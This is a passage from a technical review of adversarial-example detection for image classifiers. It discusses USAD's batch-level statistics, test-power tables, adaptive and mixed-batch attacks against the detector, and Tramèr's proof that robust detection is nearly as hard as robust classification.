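X is the clean reference set and Y is the incoming batch. If pairs of clean images have an average similarity of 0.6 and pairs of incoming images 0.8, the spreads are 0.4 and 0.2 and the statistic is 0.04. An average similarity of 0.4 among the incoming images would give the same value, so this is a two-sided test on the batch that works whether the spread rises or falls. Zhou and colleagues partly justify their method by saying that adversarial examples have higher predictive uncertainty. This is often false after a long PGD attack, but the statistic doesn't depend on it.

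The second statistic measures local stability. The detector makes 200 copies of each image, adds slight noise with a standard deviation of 1/255, and records how the features vary together across the copies. It then compares these patterns between the two sets. USAD combines both statistics, giving less weight to information they share.

To set the threshold, the detector pools the clean and incoming images, shuffles them into two new groups and recalculates the combined statistic. It does this 100 times and flags the batch if the original statistic exceeds about 95% of the shuffled values. This keeps the false-alarm rate at 5% or less when the incoming images follow the reference distribution.

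#### Test power at each radius

The table gives USAD's test power, which is the share of attacked batches that it flags. Each batch has 50 images, all of them attacked. A useless detector would score about 5%. ViT is a vision transformer.

| Radius | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, PGD | ImageNet, ResNet-50, FGSM | ImageNet, ResNet-50, PGD | ImageNet, ViT, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.3% | 13.5% | 21.7% | 100% |
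| 2/255 | 92.5% | 31.2% | 81.3% | 100% |
| 3/255 | 100% | 62.0% | 93.3% | 100% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 96.6% | 99.4% | 100% |
| 5/255 to 8/255 | 100% | 100% | 99.9% or more | 100% |

On the ResNet-50, PGD was easier to detect than FGSM at every radius up to 4/255, whereas confidence-based detectors usually have more trouble with PGD. At 4/255 on CIFAR-10, with batches of only 10 images, USAD had a power of 100%, compared with 29.2% for SAMMD, an earlier test that compares average features.

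These PGD attacks took only five steps, each a fifth of the radius. From a clean start, a pixel needs all five steps to reach the edge of the allowed region, so the attack had no steps left to optimise a full-size perturbation. Kong and colleagues' attacks reached the same point after about 40 steps and continued. Longer runs might push the features further from the clean ones and help USAD, or they might shrink the spread from too wide back to its clean value before it becomes too narrow.

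The paper has two sets of results for PGD at 4/255 on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with batches of 50. SAMMD has a power of 83.2% in one and 56.2% in the other. USAD scores 100% in both, so the size of its advantage over older tests is uncertain.

#### Adaptive attacks and mixed batches

Zhou and colleagues also let the attacker see the classifier and the detector. The attacker then tries to raise the classification loss and lower the detection statistic at the same time. The table shows the result on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 4/255.

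| Detector | Batch size | Ordinary PGD | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance discrepancy alone | 10 | 100% | 18.6% |
| Local stability alone | 10 | 48.6% | 38.8% |
| USAD | 10 | 100% | 81.8% |
| Variance discrepancy alone | 50 | 100% | 61.4% |
| Local stability alone | 50 | 100% | 91.4% |
| USAD | 50 | 100% | 100% |

The attacker could bring the spread of the features close to its clean value, but had more trouble hiding the instability under noise. Larger batches helped because they make small remaining differences easier to measure. They would not help against an attack that matched both properties exactly.

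This is the strongest recent result against an attacker who targets the detector, but a stronger attack was probably available. According to the settings, all iterative attacks ran for five iterations, far fewer than the 1,000 that Stutz and colleagues used. The objective also subtracts the detection statistic from the classification loss without a weight to balance them, and a better loss might have made the attack stronger.

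An attacker can also hide a few attacked images among clean ones. USAD's combined test had 90.0% power when 20 of the 50 images in a batch were attacked. With ten attacked images, its power fell to 35.0%, below the 77.8% of the variance discrepancy alone. An attacker who needs only one successful image could send it in an otherwise clean batch and would probably escape detection.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary shifts in the data can also trigger the detector. For example, a batch containing only photographs of trucks might have an unusual spread without any attack. They present the detector as a monitor for deciding when to apply slower checks to individual images.

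### Why robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Tramèr (2022) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a robust detector at radius ε can be used to build a robust classifier at radius ε/2. This is a general reason to doubt strong claims about detecting individual inputs.

Call a system robust on a clean image x if it accepts x with the correct label and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects the image. Now suppose that an attacker changes x by at most ε/2 to produce x′. The new classifier searches all the images within ε/2 of x′ until it finds one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. The search always succeeds, because x itself is within ε/2 of x′ and the detector accepts x. If the search finds some other image z first, its distance from x is at most:

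$$d(x, z) \leq d(x, x') + d(x', z) \leq \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

The system is robust within ε of x, so it correctly labels every image it accepts in that region. The new classifier therefore labels x′ correctly even though it isn't given x. Its robust radius is only ε/2 because the attacker's change and the search each use half of ε.

The search is too slow to run. For a CIFAR-10 image and a detector that is robust at 8/255, it covers every image within 4/255. Each of the 3,072 values can take up to nine levels, which makes up to about 10^2931 candidates. The proof shows that a robust classifier would exist, but it doesn't provide a practical one. It is still possible that fast robust detectors exist and fast robust classifiers do not.

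The reduction is most useful for checking published results. Tramèr applied it to 13 detectors and found that the claims for 11 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. Such a claim might reflect a breakthrough, but more likely the detector was tested against a weak attack.

Stutz and colleagues' low-confidence training passes this check. On SVHN at a radius of 0.06, its error rate after rejection was 53.1%, which implies a slow classifier with an error rate of roughly 53% at 0.03. Standard adversarial training had an error rate of 56.0% at 0.03, so the implied classifier would be only slightly better than an existing one.

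The same check does not work directly on an AUROC, because the reduction needs a fixed threshold and a count of the images on which the whole system is robust. The 80% AUROC that Kong and colleagues report for SDE-Net provides neither. The reduction also does not apply directly to USAD, because the search needs a result for each candidate image and USAD gives one result for a whole batch.
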